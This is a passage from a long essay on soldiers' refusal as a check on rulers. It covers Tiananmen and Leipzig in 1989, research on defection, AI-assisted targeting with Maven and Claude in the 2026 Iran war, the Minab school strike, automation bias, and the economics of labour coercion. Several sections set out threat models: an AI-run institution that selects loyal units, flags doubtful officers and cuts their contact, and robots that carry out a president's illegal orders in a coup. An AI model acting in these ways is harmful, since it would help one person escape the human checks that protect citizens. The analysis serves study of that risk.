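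For decades, outsiders knew Xu's answer mainly from a few interviews he gave after prison, until a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online in late 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to March 17, 1990. Three historians of the protests found no reason to doubt the footage, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

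In the English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu tells the judges that he had called the protests a political matter that needed a political solution. He had thought the police should be enough, and that if the army had to come, it should stay in the suburbs. He said that the lines are clear in a war, but that here soldiers could not tell good people from bad. He had warned that a commander who carried out the order might become "a sinner of history", and had said that his own superiors could dismiss him just as they had appointed him.

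In the trial footage, Xu's refusal looks less absolute than in the legend. He passed the order to his army by telephone, adding that he did not want to take part. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, notes that fellow officers talked him into leading the troops the next day, and that he began issuing instructions. But Yang Shangkun, a senior member of the commission that controls the army, had already removed him the night before. Xu had good reason to play down his defiance in court, so the video is not conclusive evidence of what he said on May 18. Witnesses claimed he had objected that the order came from the party rather than the state. He denied it, and Torigian thinks he probably did mention the legislature but never questioned the party's command of the army.

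The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. He had never tried to stop his army, which went into Beijing without him, and he told the judges that it should obey as a unit while he personally stayed out.

### From persuasion to gunfire

The army's first attempt to enter Beijing failed. From May 19, tens of thousands of residents surrounded the convoys. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, interviewed Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, whose unit was stranded on a main avenue for three days. Residents and students fed the soldiers, walked them to the toilet and argued with them the whole time. Commanders worried that the troops might waver and pulled them out.

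Over the next ten days, officers kept the soldiers in camps on the edge of the city, had them study Deng's speeches and told them that a subversive minority was trying to overthrow the party. Meanwhile, the leadership mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. On June 3 it ordered them to retake the square by early the next morning "at any cost".

Orders about shooting were much vaguer. The historian Wu Renhua told Jacobs and Buckley that leaders approved live fire between 9:30 and 10 that night. Officers passed the decision on by word of mouth, and it probably did not reach every unit. It also did not specify whether to fire into the air or at people. Many soldiers had rifles but no tear gas or shields. A man who rode in with the 38th, now under a new commander, recalled that nobody told the soldiers to shoot. After people attacked them with bricks and iron bars,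 they fired into the air and then into the crowd. Most estimates of civilian deaths range from several hundred to more than 1,000, though some are higher.

When Xu Feng, a division commander, learned of the killing, he quietly disobeyed by keeping his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretending that his radio had broken. His men did not have to choose whether to fire, but other units took the square.

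### The march in Leipzig

The East German government intended to stop the march. Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, reconstructs the preparations from official records. On October 8 the party leader, Erich Honecker, ordered officials to prevent further unrest "from the outset". The police planned to keep people in Leipzig from forming a march. If that failed, the forces would split the march, encircle or break up the separate groups, and arrest the ringleaders. They had rehearsed this the day before.

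Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, and more than 70,000 came. The march set off at about 6:15 in the evening. At 6:35 the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's agreement that his men should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the senior party official in charge that night, then ordered them to take no action unless someone attacked them. Hackenberg had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed the station.

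Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, an account by the museum in the city's former secret police headquarters, adds that the police chief suggested retreat and that Honecker could not be reached. Commanders on the spot asked for permission not to attack and a minister gave it, so Leipzig was not a mutiny.

Many in the lower ranks also disobeyed, most of them silently. The factory militias were part-time units of workers under party control. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander. The web page *9 October in Leipzig* says the letter was commissioned and left no doubt that the forces were ready for violence. On the night, according to Hertle, only one militia battalion turned up at full strength. Five companies had between 40 and 58 per cent of their men, and the other men had stayed at home or joined the other side.

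### What differed

Neither government told its forces clearly when to shoot. But the soldiers in Beijing had a fixed objective, a deadline and a leader who would accept deaths to meet it. Deng Xiaoping had overridden the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who refused to enforce martial law. In Leipzig, the forces had clear orders only for the original plan. When it failed, harsher action required a new order, and nobody in Berlin gave one in time. East Germany's leaders also could not count on Soviet tanks, which had crushed an uprising there in 1953.

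The Chinese leadership could also draw on units from distant provinces, whose men had no neighbours in the crowd. Leipzig's militiamen worked in local factories and might easily have met a colleague there. This difference probably mattered, but it is not a full explanation, because the 38th came from a neighbouring province and was among the most violent units in Beijing.

Both governments told their forces that the protesters were enemies of the state. In China, commanders moved the soldiers away from the people who had been contradicting this claim and into closed camps, where they heard it for ten days. In Leipzig, much of what the men encountered that afternoon contradicted the claim. Activists had printed 30,000 leaflets appealing to marchers and security forces to avoid violence, and three local party secretaries and the conductor Kurt Masur had signed a public appeal for calm. The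 marchers did nothing that looked to the police like an attack.

People who refused orders were much easier to replace in Beijing than in Leipzig. Deng's side removed one general overnight, and when Xu Feng's division went missing, it had many other divisions. It also had two weeks between the first attempt and the second. In Leipzig the commanders had perhaps an hour, and the government was holding most of its army back. The government could have tried again the following Monday with more men, but even larger crowds came out, and the day after, the Politburo forced Honecker to resign.

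### Refusing alone and refusing together

A soldier who refuses an order alone goes to prison or worse, but if most of the army refuses with him, nobody is left to arrest him. His choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do as well as what he thinks of the order.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let P be what a soldier would suffer for refusing while the others obey, and G what he would suffer from obeying, through guilt or the fear of a later trial. Let p be the chance, as he sees it, that enough others will refuse to make punishment impossible. He refuses if

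G > (1 − p) × P, or equivalently p > 1 − G/P

If a soldier considers punishment five times as bad as obeying, he will refuse only if he is more than 80 per cent confident that enough others will refuse too. An army of such men will carry out the order if each puts the chance of that at 50 per cent, and will refuse if each puts it at 90 per cent. A soldier who considers obeying worse than punishment will refuse whatever he expects others to do. Xu may have been one, at least on May 18, since he later told the historian Yang Jisheng that he would rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history.

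Chinese leaders did several things that kept p low. Wu suspects that they summoned generals one at a time to stop them from sharing their doubts. According to Zhang Gang, a former party researcher whom Jacobs and Buckley interviewed, the leaders also disconnected many of the special telephones that senior officials used to talk to each other. Seven senior military figures signed a petition against using the army, but people doubted that the copies circulating in Beijing were genuine. After Xu's removal, officers of the 38th had to assemble, condemn him and pledge obedience. A public pledge like this leads each officer to expect the others to obey, even if most of them are lying.

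A large crowd can raise p. *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution* (Apolte, 2022) models how mass protest lets the heads of the security forces coordinate on standing aside without conspiring. Everyone sees the same crowd and knows that the others have seen it too. Leipzig fits this model well. Interior ministry officials in Berlin watched the march on a live television feed, and Hertle reports that they were as shocked as the police on the spot. A policeman in Leipzig could reasonably guess that none of his superiors wanted to attack.

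The model leaves out that soldiers who expect a mutiny may prepare to fight the mutineers. Rumours spread through the Chinese military that the whole 38th Army had refused to enter Beijing. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in another army, feared that he would have to fight the 38th, and took a rifle and extra ammunition. For refusal to spread, soldiers have to believe that other soldiers will refuse to shoot at them as well as at the crowd.

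### How much defection matters

Defection means soldiers, police or officials refusing orders or changing sides. The best-known estimate of its effect comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns. They counted only large, systematic breakdowns in the security forces' obedience, not individual desertions. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in this part of the analysis, defection made success 46 times more likely. It had no significant effect for violent campaigns.

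The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of probabilities. A campaign with a 20 per cent chance of success has odds of one success to four failures. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 successes for each failure, or a chance of about 92 per cent, leaving aside partial successes. That is still an enormous effect, and an estimate this large from 94 cases is bound to be imprecise.

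Causation may also run partly in the other direction, because soldiers often abandon a government that is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, at its peak, and acknowledged that they could not establish what caused what. The data also omit campaigns that governments crushed before anyone noticed them, which makes protest look more successful than it is. Only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defection by the security forces.

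Later estimates are more modest. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, cited in Nennstiel's *Interacting with Security Forces* (2025), analysed 80 nonviolent campaigns and found that major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 per cent. Nennstiel rejects some scholars' stronger claim that a nonviolent campaign cannot win without defections.

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, looked only at the most dangerous moments. They picked out 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which the police had failed to contain mostly peaceful protests against a dictator, who then needed the army. Counting the outcomes in their list gives:

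| What the army did | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (of 5 with data) |

Armies most often obeyed, but leaders frequently fell even when the army obeyed, usually because of pressure from inside the regime. The army's choice made a much larger difference to what came afterwards than to whether the leader fell. Five years later, the country was democratic in four fifths of the cases where the army shifted its loyalty, compared with about a quarter of those where it cracked down. Some of that gap may exist because armies desert more readily in countries that are already closer to democracy.

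The categories are also rough. Croissant and colleagues classify East Germany as a loyalty shift because the army stayed in its barracks, but the government itself had chosen to keep most of the army in the background. They classify China as a crackdown, which is accurate for June but omits the troops who turned back in May.

Stephan and Chenoweth had expected peaceful protest to make defection more likely, but found no significant effect. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) attribute this partly to counting every kind of disloyalty together. When they separated the kinds, they found that peaceful campaigns made forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support on a large scale. Desertion and changing sides were more common in violent conflicts. Xu Feng's broken radio and Leipzig's half-empty militia companies are both examples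 of shirking, which is safer than open refusal because a commander can't easily prove it.

### Mass armies and democracy

An old theory holds that ordinary people gained political power because rulers needed many of them to fight. Aristotle thought that cavalry favoured oligarchy, since horses were expensive, and that light infantry and navies favoured democracy. Athens relied on warships rowed by thousands of men, many of them poor citizens who could vote. In the usual modern version, armoured horsemen sustained the medieval aristocracy, firearms made large infantry armies decisive, and governments eventually had to give their soldiers a say in government. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

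The timing fits badly, because pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, some three centuries before anything like mass democracy. Tsarist Russia and Communist China both raised huge infantry armies without becoming democratic. Athens's heavy infantry bought their own armour, so their influence may have come as much from property and organisation as from numbers.

A different objection is that legitimacy matters more than weapons. An army can win a battle, but governing afterwards requires people to pay taxes, keep working and report bombers to the police. The United States defeated the Iraqi army within weeks in 2003, then spent years trying to secure the country. On this view, a state that most people reject will be poor and insecure however well armed it is, unless it is prepared to kill or expel them. The need for cooperation protects people less where a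 ruler wants only a mine or an oil field and needs few local people to run it.

The events of 1989 offer evidence for both sides. East Germany's government still had its weapons at the end of the year, but it had lost the authority to use them, and voters removed the ruling party in March 1990. In Beijing, huge numbers of residents had rejected martial law, but the Communist Party retook the city in a night and has ruled ever since. Its officers still considered it legitimate, and even Xu accepted in court that the party commanded the army. A government can survive for quite some time after losing public support if its soldiers still think its orders are valid.

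### A check that rulers can weaken

Human soldiers are therefore a real but unreliable check on governments. All 19 crackdowns in Croissant and colleagues' list required soldiers who would use violence against mostly peaceful crowds, and the governments found them. Refusal by a few, even by a famous general, changes little if others can take their place.

Tófalvi (2013) argues in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* that autocrats secure soldiers' loyalty by giving them money and privileges, and by recruiting in ways that keep them distant from the rest of society. But Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a wide range of measures to protect himself from them. Officers may see little reason to save a ruler who has distrusted them for years.

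Controlling information is just as useful to rulers. Nennstiel notes that protesters in Belarus in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021 used encrypted messages to reach individual members of the security forces. A soldier who can read those messages may learn that others share his doubts.

An AI-run institution that depended on human soldiers could use all of these methods, and probably use them better. Software could pick the units with the fewest ties to a city, flag officers who seemed doubtful and keep them from contacting each other. It could also make the decisions that officials in Leipzig did not make. Much of the restraint there came from officials who looked at a screen and did not want to order bloodshed, and replacing them would not require robots. A system might be built to hold back in the same situation, but whoever controlled it could have that changed. The institution would have more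 trouble dealing with militiamen who stayed at home, as some did in Leipzig.

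## Soldiers acting on machine-selected targets in the Iran war, 2026

General Xu Qinxian refused his orders because he could foresee what would happen when soldiers met a crowd in Beijing. An officer who approves an air strike on a screen is less able to foresee the result, especially if software has found the target, described it and proposed the weapon. The United States fought this way when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System program. According to the military's preliminary findings, one of the places they hit was a primary school in Minab.

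### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. The data company Palantir builds the version that officers now use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains most of the process:

1. The system puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. By 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 sources.
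2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the units that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The strike request goes to the chain of command for approval, as CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes from army exercises.
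5. After the strike, the system displays the results. It can also read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Maven also contained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use it to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

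People formally decide what to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). By April 8 his forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. On the first day, they struck one target every 86 seconds on average.

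That average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams worked at once. Staff had also prepared some of the work in advance, and *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), from Senator Kaine's office, refers to preselected lists of targets for the opening strikes. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators had very little time to review each target and that mistakes would follow. Noah Sylvia of the defence think tank RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the speed also put commanders under pressure to produce targets faster.

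An earlier case shows how little a human decision can add to what the software has found. In October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, with most of their surveillance equipment pointed at his compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men in the vehicle died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The commander made the decision to attack, but only the software had detected the vehicle, and the raid left little time to find out who was in it.

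### The school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and a pharmacy next to it on the first morning of the war. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because of the news. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils, and early reports put it above 170.

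The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and US records still listed it that way. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. There may have been later chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

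The AI's contribution is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as human error in wartime. Former officers said much the same in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). However, Klare also cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. By September, press accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review described a larger role for the software. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the findings the article summarises, which were outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

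Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not part of the inquiry, believed that a person had still made the final decision.

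In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The 2015 strike took place two years before Project Maven existed, so the US military could make such a mistake without this software. The software may still have made the mistake in Minab more likely.

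The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July President Donald Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible (Associated Press, 2026). O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still published nothing by November 26.

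Several of these explanations are compatible. People may have entered a wrong label years ago, the software may have treated it as current, and a hurried reviewer may have accepted it. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether a slower process with more analysts would have caught the error.

### What there was to refuse

Armies have long expected soldiers to refuse some orders, and an order to bomb a school in session is one of the clearest cases. But according to published accounts, nobody involved in the Minab strike needed to know that the target was a school. A reviewer who checked the target against the database would have found a match. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to coordinates its crew receives from someone else. According to the IBTimes UK summary, US personnel realised within hours what they had hit,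 but by then it was too late to refuse.

The model of refusal from 1989 can include this uncertainty. There, P was the punishment for refusing while others obey, G the suffering from having obeyed, and p the chance that enough others would refuse too. Let q be the chance, as the officer sees it, that the order is wrong. The officer now refuses if

q × G > (1 − p) × P

Suppose an officer thinks killing children would be ten times as bad as being punished for refusing, and expects no one else to refuse. The officer then refuses only when q, the chance that the target is wrong, is above 10 per cent. If one target in 100 is wrong and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, q is 1 per cent for each target, and the officer approves them all. In 1,000 strikes, about ten hit the wrong place, although everyone involved would have refused to hit those places knowingly. These numbers are invented, but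 they show how conscience can fail as a check without anyone becoming callous. A note on the screen that the site had changed since its last review might have raised q enough to stop the strike.

The concealment is partly due to the software's design. Software that can combine 179 sources could also show the age of each record and search for signs of a school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they do not get them. He was more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

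Maven's more distinctive effect is to reduce the number of people involved in targeting, since speed and ignorance were already problems for soldiers before AI. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Software removed nearly all of those people from the work without using robots. They did not have an equal say, and many of them just moved data between computers, but each could have noticed something odd, complained or spoken to a journalist.

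Companies can also refuse to take part. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic had some leverage because Claude was hard to replace quickly. A Pentagon official admitted that replacing it took a lot of work and promised never to depend on one supplier again, which would leave later suppliers with less leverage.

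### Experiments on trusting and obeying machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when contrary evidence is available. Much of the classic research comes from aviation and is more than 25 years old. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they had been told that the gauges contradicting it were fully reliable.

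Professionals did not do much better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. All who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two thirds later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. This is a particular problem for later inquiries, because an officer might sincerely but wrongly report having checked.

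*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two more recent experiments, with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first study and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were students and internet volunteers who knew that nobody would die, so trained officers might well resist more. But officers might also defer more, because their systems are usually right, while these robots were guessing.

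Knowing more about AI does seem to reduce overreliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were less inclined to.

Research on obedience tests whether people will do what they believe is wrong because an authority tells them to. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 men continued to the highest setting on a machine that they thought was giving another man electric shocks. His later variations, also half a century old, are closer to the situation in a targeting cell. When the volunteer only did a supporting task and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When two other supposed volunteers quit, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. When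 the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, about a fifth of the volunteers did.

The telephone result suggests that people may obey a remote machine less readily than a person in the room. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) found this in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, when participants had to rename thousands of computer files by hand. Twelve of 14 kept going for a human experimenter, compared with 6 of 13 for a small robot. But in *Obedience to Robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) found about 90 per cent obedience to either a robot or a professor in a version of Milgram's experiment in Poland. Both samples were small, so how much authority a machine has by itself remains uncertain.

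This may not matter much for Maven. The software supplied evidence and a human superior gave the order, so automation bias and obedience would both make soldiers more likely to carry it out.

### Why robots might still be decisive

Concealment only goes so far in controlling soldiers, because troops who surround a parliament, for example, can see what it is. Davidson and colleagues see rulers' need for soldiers as a limit on their power. They think AI removes that limit most dangerously when autonomous weapons and robots fully replace soldiers, because such forces could obey one person. On this view, physical automation is central to the worst outcome.

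They give an example of how it might happen without anyone planning a coup. As tension with a rival state rises, the military hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but do not settle which comes first. Later the president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. A human army given the same order would contain at least a few people like Xu, and the president could not be sure how many.

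A ruler might not need to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The danger from robots therefore comes sooner, since a modest number might be enough. But this also weakens the claim that robots are required, because Ehrhardt took Berlin with 5,000 men, and a few battalions of people could be found or deceived.

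A deceived soldier may discover the deception within hours, as the personnel behind the Minab strike apparently did, and soldiers who willingly supported a coup can later change their minds. A ruler with robots could dismiss even the willing soldiers. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy such systems from several suppliers. They wrote in April 2025 about AI far more capable than any that existed then, and their argument depends on machines that can do nearly everything a soldier does.

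An order to arrest people from a list compiled by software falls between the missile and parliament cases. Police meet the people on the list one at a time, and each arrest can look routine. An officer would see the person's face but not the evidence or the pattern across 10,000 arrests. An AI-run institution could probably have human police make many such arrests before enough officers shared what they had seen to recognize the pattern.

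### How far machines have replaced soldiers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested replacing soldiers with machines more than any other war. Ukrainian officials attributed roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in 2025 to drones. Most of those drones still had a human pilot, and when software took over, it was often only for the last part of the flight, after jamming had cut the signal. In an article republished by Air Force Times, the Ukrainian drone developer Matviyuk said automatic targeting caught fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. According to the same article, Maven identifies objects with an overall accuracy of roughly 60 per cent.

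On the ground, robots have mostly carried supplies and brought back the wounded. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukraine's had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. Some have also fought, as when Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv in December 2024 using only drones and ground robots. In July 2025, another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present.

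Holding ground has been harder to hand over to machines, because whoever or whatever holds it has to stay there, keep watch and survive. One Ukrainian unit reported that a robot with a machine gun had defended a position for 45 days, although crews had to reload and service it every couple of days. Elsewhere, small groups of infantry stayed in dugouts for weeks because drones made relieving them so dangerous. Robots have probably taken over more of this work since early 2026. They have also created jobs for pilots, mechanics and signals specialists, who could refuse to work, but who are further away and see less of what they are doing.

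Policing a population is a different task. Police have to question people, search homes, tell a smuggler from a shopkeeper and hold prisoners. Russia has controlled occupied Ukrainian towns with human police, security officers and local collaborators. Drones can terrorise people. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. The attacks drove thousands of residents away but did not give Russia control of the city. The drones had human pilots, who attacked even though they could see on their screens that they were chasing civilians.

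A ruler who only wanted to clear a crowd from a square might therefore manage with drones and a few hundred willing pilots. Running the country afterwards would still take large numbers of human police, unless robots became much better at dealing with people than the ones used in Ukraine.

### The understanding between Washington and Beijing

The US and China, the countries with the largest AI industries, both say they want people to stay in charge. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports his statement, but adds that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's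 term for AI). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control".

Without a text, it is impossible to know what either side would count as involvement. If Petraeus is right about Minab, a person approved that strike, so it would have met the standard Bessent described. A stricter rule might set a minimum review time or require a second source for every target, but it would slow both armies, and neither could easily verify the other's compliance. A limit on the number of armed robots would more directly address the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Bessent's description also covers only military decisions, so it leaves out the police.

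## Peasants after the Black Death and enslaved workers in the American Civil War

British miners and German railwaymen had leverage partly because others needed their work and could not quickly replace them. Peasants after a plague and enslaved people on cotton plantations were also needed and hard to replace, but the people who depended on their work often responded with force. England lost about half its population after 1348, and its peasants became freer. In Russia and Poland, two or three centuries later, landowners who were short of workers secured laws that tied peasants to the land. In the American South, enslaved people did indispensable work for generations but gained nothing from it until the Union army came close enough for them to escape to it.

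### England after the plague

The Black Death killed between 45 and 65 per cent of England's people in 1348–50, according to *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024). Many of the survivors were serfs, peasants who owed their lord labour or payments and could not leave without permission. Lords now had too few people to work their land. From 1349 English law capped wages and restricted workers' movement, so that employers would not have to outbid each other.

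In an earlier draft of their 2022 survey, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama judged the wage caps highly effective during the 1350s and less so afterwards. Prices had risen by 27 per cent between 1348 and 1350, and the real wages of London building labourers at first fell by about a fifth, then rose until the middle of the 15th century.

How quickly farm wages rose after the Black Death depended heavily on how easily workers could leave. Labourers hired by the day earned about 0.13 shillings in 1349 and 0.25 shillings in 1350, so their pay nearly doubled in a year. Claridge and colleagues compared them with workers whom lords hired by the year, whose pay took until the 1430s to double from about 25 shillings a year to 50. Both groups had survived the same plague, but the day labourers could move to another farm more easily.

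Force was only part of the reason for the delay. Lords paid annual workers mostly in grain, which protected the workers when a bad harvest made food expensive. From the 1370s bad harvests became less frequent, workers found better alternatives, and employers became less able to act together to hold wages down. The cash share of annual pay rose from about 20 to 35 per cent, and clerks began to record these workers by name.

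Lords also kept demanding the old dues from their serfs, which, along with high taxes, provoked the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. The government crushed the revolt, but serfdom continued to decline and had almost disappeared by 1500. Some historians doubt that this was the "golden age" for workers that older accounts describe, since nobody could count on finding work at the new day rates all year. These historians question how much richer people became far more than whether serfdom declined.

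### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Domar (1969) started from Russia, where the opposite happened. He asked how a landowner who does no work can live off an estate when good land is plentiful. A peasant who can start a farm nearby will not work for less than that farm would yield, and paying that much leaves the landowner no rent. The landowner therefore has to stop peasants from leaving.

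Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist in pairs, but never all three together:

- The American North had free land and free farmers, and therefore few large landlords.
- Russia had free land and a class of landowners, and it made its peasants serfs.
- Western Europe around 1300 had landowners and increasingly free peasants, but so many people that land was scarce and landowners could live on rent.

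In the last combination, where the country is crowded, a free labourer costs little more than a slave, so there is no point in owning people. Domar writes that peasants then gain their freedom "provided they stay poor".

In Russia, peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In Poland, the constitution of 1493 still let peasants leave once they had settled accounts with their landlord, but by the end of the 16th century they had become serfs too. Serfdom came much too late in both countries for the Black Death to have been the direct cause. Russia's central districts lost people after 1550 because peasants fled taxes, raids and the terror of Ivan the Terrible, many of them to newly conquered land along the Volga. The state was also almost constantly at war and paid its cavalrymen with estates, which were worthless without peasants. Great magnates had been luring peasants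 away from these smaller landowners, so they protected the peasants' freedom to move until they lost power themselves.

Domar admitted that his argument did not explain England after 1348, where land became plentiful but serfdom did not return. He suggested that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their workers wanted to be able to attract workers from other estates. He also conceded that the outcome depended on government action, which his argument could not predict.

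### When scarcity makes force pay

Other historians had argued that scarcity frees workers. After the plague, English peasants could go to a town or, as VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* notes, take over vacant holdings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) models both this effect and Domar's.

A landlord in the model can offer a worker pay, threaten force, or both. A worker who leaves gets U − F, where U is what the worker could get elsewhere and F is the harm the landlord can do to someone who tries to leave. Guards and courts that favor the landlord raise F, as does confiscating identity papers, which some employers of migrant workers still do. A worker who stays chooses how hard to work. Harder work raises e, the chance of a good harvest, and a good harvest is worth V to the landlord. The landlord can reward workers for a good harvest and punish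 them for a bad one, but cannot fine them because they have no savings.

Each extra unit of force makes leaving one unit worse for the worker, so the landlord can cut the reward for a good harvest by one unit. The landlord pays that reward only when the harvest is good, so the average saving is e, the probability of a good harvest. Effort raises that probability, and force therefore saves the landlord the most when the landlord wants the most effort from a worker.

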